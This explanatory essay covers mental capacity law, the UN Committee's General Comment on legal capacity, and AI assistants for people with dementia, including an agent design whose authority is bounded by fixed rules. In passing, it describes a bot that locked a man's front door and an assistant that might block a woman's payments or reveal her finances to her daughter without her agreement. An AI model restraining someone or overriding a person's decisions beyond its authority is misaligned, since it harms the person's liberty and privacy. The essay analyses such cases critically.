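Meng and colleagues suggest that an app could relax its controls for people who consistently make good decisions on less serious matters, and adjust them when someone seems tired or confused. Such an app would have to watch for signs like slow replies, and a man who answered slowly after a bad night might find that he needed his daughter's permission again. It would be fairer for the app to tell him before adding a restriction and let him challenge it. Meng and colleagues also recommend showing users which decisions need approval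 and why, and letting them mark the ones they consider their own. Nobody has tested these proposals, but people with mild impairment could help design the controls while they can still explain what they want. The man with the reminder could then say which changes he wants his family to check, and whose face the app should scan.

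## Mental capacity law: when someone else may decide

An app can give a son the final say over his father's reminders, but that doesn't give him the legal right to decide for his father. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when one adult may make a decision for another. It rests on five principles:

1. Others must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
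2. They can't treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her.
3. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she is unable to decide.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in her best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to make a particular decision when she has to make it. She is unable to make the decision if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of each option and of not deciding.

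The test is less demanding than it may sound. Someone who remembers the information only briefly can still pass, and she is entitled to an explanation in simple language or pictures. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* suggest making sure she is somewhere comfortable or asking an expert to help her express her views, and they count blinking to mean yes or no as communicating.

Capacity is therefore specific to one decision at one time. It can differ between decisions and between morning and evening, as Pat's abilities might. A diagnosis alone can't establish that someone lacks it.

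If she does lack capacity, whoever decides for her must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and her values, and must encourage her to take part. They should also consult the people who care for her, where practicable. But her wishes are only one consideration, and the decision can go against them.

Relatives make small decisions of this kind every day. The Act protects them from liability for acts of care or treatment if they have taken reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. Restraint must also be necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to the risk. Restricting someone's movement counts as restraint even if he doesn't resist, so these conditions would apply to the bot that locked Felix's front door while his wife was shopping. A lock that closed whenever he came near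 would be hard to defend if nobody had considered whether he could decide to go for a walk.

### Will and preferences instead of best interests

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a contract. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets Article 12 to mean that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, even for one decision.

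The Committee rejects tests like the one in the Act on the grounds that people apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that the tests depend on an assessor's ability to judge the inner workings of someone's mind accurately. It wants countries to replace them with supported decision-making, which means helping a person reach and express her own decision. The support could come from a friend she trusts, or from a bank that explains its services in plain language. She can refuse it or end it at any time.

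When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. The Committee says this must replace decisions in her best interests.

The Comment calls for abolishing substitute decision-making, which it defines by three features, including decisions based on a person's supposed objective best interests. The United Nations (2018) later corrected the "and" between these features to "or", so one feature is now apparently enough. The definition could therefore cover even a representative whom the person chose herself, because the Act requires that representative to act in her best interests.

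### Objections to the Comment

Critics argue that somebody still has to decide for a person who is unconscious or whose wishes nobody can work out. The Committee can reply that the decision-maker must now ask what the person would want instead of what would be good for her. That is a real change, but the new question can be just as hard to answer. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, notes that the Committee has given little guidance on how to answer it, and argues that the "best" interpretation isn't simply the most accurate one.

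A person's will and her preferences can also conflict. Someone may want above all to keep her savings for her grandchildren, but also want to send the money to a man who calls her every day. Her family can't tell which to follow from the instruction to respect both.

The most serious worry is exploitation. The Comment calls for protection against undue influence, while preserving "the right to take risks and make mistakes". But it describes undue influence as occurring between a person and her supporter, with signs such as fear, threats or deception. That description doesn't cover a stranger on the telephone, although the same reasoning ought to apply to him.

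The Committee's complaint about discrimination is harder to answer. Suppose two people fall for the same bad investment and neither can weigh the risk, one because of dementia and the other because he is infatuated with the seller. The Act lets someone else decide only for the person with dementia. Defenders of the Act can reply that removing the impairment requirement would let the state overrule anybody's foolish choices. That explains why the requirement exists, but the Act still treats the two people unequally.

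The Comment is the Committee's interpretation of the treaty, and governments have responded to it in very different ways. The Committee has maintained its position, and findings compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025) include the Committee's concern that many disabled people in Finland were still under guardianship. In England and Wales, the best interests rule was still in force in 2026.

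### An assistant that notices unusual bank transfers

Suppose Ruth is 79, has dementia and manages her own bank account. Her AI assistant sees that she has made three payments to someone new this week and is about to send him £2,000. It could block the payment, tell her daughter Anna, or ask Ruth about it.

Both standards favour asking Ruth first. Unusual payments don't show that she lacks capacity, and a good question is a form of support. The assistant might say who the money is going to and how much she would have left, then ask what the payment is for. The right next step depends on her answer.

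| Ruth's situation | Mental Capacity Act | General Comment |
|---|---|---|
| She understands the payment and wants to make it | It goes through, even if it is unwise | It goes through |
| Someone has deceived her, and she changes her mind when she learns this | The assistant helps her cancel it | The assistant helps her cancel it |
| Someone has deceived her, and she loses each explanation before she can use it | A person with legal authority may stop it in her best interests | Others protect her from the caller, and may stop the payment only if that is the best interpretation of her will |
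| Nobody has deceived her, but she can't weigh what the payment would do to her | A person with legal authority may stop it in her best interests | Others keep supporting her, and she may take the risk |

In the second row, Ruth believes that her bank's security team told her to move the money. Many people without dementia are deceived by the same kind of fraud, so the mistake doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. The assistant could explain the fraud and offer to ring the bank on the number printed on her card.

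In the third row, the caller rings back each time and Ruth starts again. The two standards might still lead to the same result. A supporter of the Comment could say that Ruth is trying to protect her savings, so stopping the payment carries out her will. A critic would say this is really a best-interests decision, since Ruth is clearly saying she wants to pay.

The standards differ in the fourth row, where Ruth wants to give the £2,000 to a television preacher and can't grasp that she won't be able to heat her home. The Act allows someone to stop her, while the Comment treats this as a mistake she is entitled to make. The Act seems better if she would really go cold, but the Comment's warning still matters because an assessor who dislikes the preacher may be too quick to find that she can't weigh the decision.

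Even under the Act, Anna can't stop the payment just because she is Ruth's daughter. The protection for relatives covers care and treatment, and blocking a bank transfer doesn't obviously count as either. She would need to hold a power of attorney or be appointed by the court. Banks have separate powers to delay payments they suspect are fraudulent, whether or not the customer has capacity.

Telling Anna is less drastic than blocking the payment, but it reveals Ruth's finances, and that can't be undone. If Ruth is able to decide who should know, the assistant needs her agreement. Anna might also have an interest in the payment, for example if the payee is her husband. Ruth should therefore choose in advance whom the assistant may alert, and ideally name a second person in case the first is involved in the payment.

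### Deciding in advance

Ruth can appoint Anna as her attorney under a lasting power of attorney, a registered document that lets Anna decide for her, including after Ruth loses capacity. A power over money can take effect while Ruth still has capacity, but one over health and welfare applies only to decisions that Ruth can't make herself, or that Anna reasonably believes she can't. Ruth can add conditions, such as a rule that Anna must speak to her before stopping a payment, and she can revoke the power while she has the capacity to do so. The Act limits the gifts Anna can make from Ruth's money, mostly to reasonable presents on customary occasions and donations to charities Ruth might have supported.

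In England and Wales, an attorney must be an adult human or, for financial matters only, a trust corporation. The woman who wanted to name a bot in her legal papers therefore couldn't make it her attorney, though she could ask a human attorney to consult its records.

An advance decision is narrower, and only lets a person refuse a specified medical treatment for a time when she can no longer consent to it. If it is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same effect as a refusal made with full capacity when the treatment is being considered. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it before a witness. She can't use an advance decision to demand a treatment or control a bank account. A written statement about money or daily life is evidence of her wishes, but doesn't bind anyone.

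The Comment says that the person should decide when her instructions start and stop applying, and that the timing shouldn't depend on a finding that she lacks mental capacity.

### When someone now wants something else

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following a person's earlier wishes. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed reading, though she seemed to jump around in the book, and she painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin imagined that years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had an infection doctors could easily cure.

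Dworkin thought that they should respect the refusal. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values.
2. Doing this takes a sense of one's life as a whole, which Margo has lost.
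3. Her present wishes therefore lack the authority of an autonomous choice, while her earlier decision keeps it.
4. Her critical interests also survive, even though she no longer thinks about them, so treating her could make her life as a whole worse.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and have no such plan for their whole lives. Someone who signs a refusal may also know little about living with dementia, and can't revise the refusal if she later finds that she enjoys her life. Dresser would give much more weight to the person as she is now. Margo would die if the document were followed, and it is hard to see what she would gain.

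The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputed the second step in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), arguing that a person can value something without grasping her life as a whole. Valuing is more than wanting, because someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect is often tied to it. Jaworska described a man with Alzheimer's who was proud of helping with a research project and dismissed his day centre's activities as filler. He may have needed help to act on this value, but it was his own. Her argument protects people who can still value things, but it does less for someone with only passing desires, which may be Margo's situation.

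The same dispute can arise over small sums. Suppose Ruth wrote at 70 that nobody should let her give money to strangers, because she wanted to leave something to her grandchildren. At 79 she sees an advertisement for a donkey sanctuary and wants to send it £20 a month. Dworkin's argument supports following her written statement. Dresser would point to the pleasure Ruth gets from the sanctuary's letters. Jaworska would ask why she wants to give. If Ruth says that a decent person looks after animals, the payment expresses a value, and the assistant should help her make it. The bank record doesn't show whether she is acting on a value or an impulse, so somebody has to ask her.

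The Act doesn't fully settle the conflict for medical refusals. An advance decision becomes invalid if the person who made it does something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. Formally withdrawing the decision requires capacity, but the wording leaves unclear whether inconsistent behaviour must also occur while the person has capacity. A lawyer could argue that Margo's years of evident enjoyment are inconsistent with her refusal, or that only things she did before losing capacity count.

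### Consent that continues

Consent given once soon becomes poor evidence of what a person wants if she forgets giving it or no longer likes what she agreed to. In 2007, the nursing researcher Jan Dewing proposed a method called process consent for research with people who have dementia. Researchers first learn how a person usually shows that she is content or upset. They then seek her consent, check it again as the study goes on, and treat signs of distress or withdrawal as reasons to stop.

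An assistant could do something similar by briefly saying, at intervals, what it is monitoring and asking whether to continue. It would also have to notice nonverbal refusals. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 48 studies, lists forgotten, removed and resisted devices as a compliance problem. Some of the people who took off a wristband may have been refusing it. Sensors in the walls or floor avoid the compliance problem, but people can't refuse them by taking them off.

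Behaviour gained much more legal weight in June 2026, when the UK Supreme Court ruled on *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Under the court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, people who lacked capacity to decide where to live counted as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. That entitled them to legal safeguards, including access to a court, even if they seemed content. The court has now overruled that decision and held that a person who lacks capacity can give "valid consent" to her confinement if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can show whether she is happy with them. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026), in *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty*, confirmed that the new definition applied immediately across the UK.

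*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that this test is lower than the Act's test of capacity. Silence can count as consent if the person understands her situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object. The court added that sedatives may suppress objections, and that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

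The ruling resembles the UN Committee's view in giving legal effect to the wishes of people who fail a capacity test. Yet three charities for disabled people and people with mental health problems called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). Their alarm makes sense, because a person who seems to consent can lose the independent checks that might have revealed she was unhappy. Wells (2026) suggests in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court may have permitted a breach of Magna Carta's rule against detention except by law.

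The court thought it arbitrary to disregard the views of everyone who lacks capacity because some of them find it hard to express any, and it worried about needless intrusion into their lives. Much now depends on how well staff can distinguish contentment from resignation. They can learn very little from the silence of someone who would stay silent whether content or resigned, as with the health app users who never complained.

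Objections still carry great weight. In October 2026, a judge considered the case of BW, who was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports that the judge called her situation "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. The Supreme Court's ruling concerns confinement, so an assistant can't rely on it to treat Ruth's silence as permission to share her bank records.

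### An agent with limited authority

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, propose an agent for home care whose authority applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A language model interprets what has happened and proposes an action. A separate program with fixed rules then decides whether the agent may carry it out. The rules depend on the kind of action:

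| Class | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Record an event | Note a routine event at home |
| A1 | Make a suggestion | Suggest reviewing a change in sleep |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that the care plan already authorises | Give a reminder the person has agreed to |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary |
| A4 | Never act by itself | Diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny a service |

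Each A3 approval records who gave it, in what role, what it covers, when it expires and which version of the care record it was based on. The agent can't rely on an approval after that record has changed. If Ruth's care plan allowed it, asking her about a payment could be an A2 action, while telling Anna would be A3. Locking Felix's door would be A4, and the design gives the agent no tool for doing it.

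People with the proper authority record what a person can decide and what she wants. The program checks that record and doesn't assess capacity itself. Medda and Gong stress that being an available relative doesn't give someone authority.

They tested the design on 18 scripted scenarios, such as a person withdrawing permission to contact a relative. It handled all 18 correctly and took no unauthorised actions. A simple system that matched events to actions handled two correctly, and a stand-in for an AI planner without memory or fixed rules handled one. When they removed the rule-checking program from the design, it took five unauthorised actions.

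These results show that the rules work as written. Medda and Gong wrote the scenarios from the same requirements as the design, used simulated tools and scripted the proposals that a language model would normally make. No patient, relative or care worker took part. They acknowledge that their rules simplify consent and capacity, and that they did not measure usability or the burden on caregivers. None of the 18 scenarios includes a person whose capacity changes between morning and evening, or one who now wants something she once ruled out. In either case, someone would have to notice the change and update the record before the program could respond to it.
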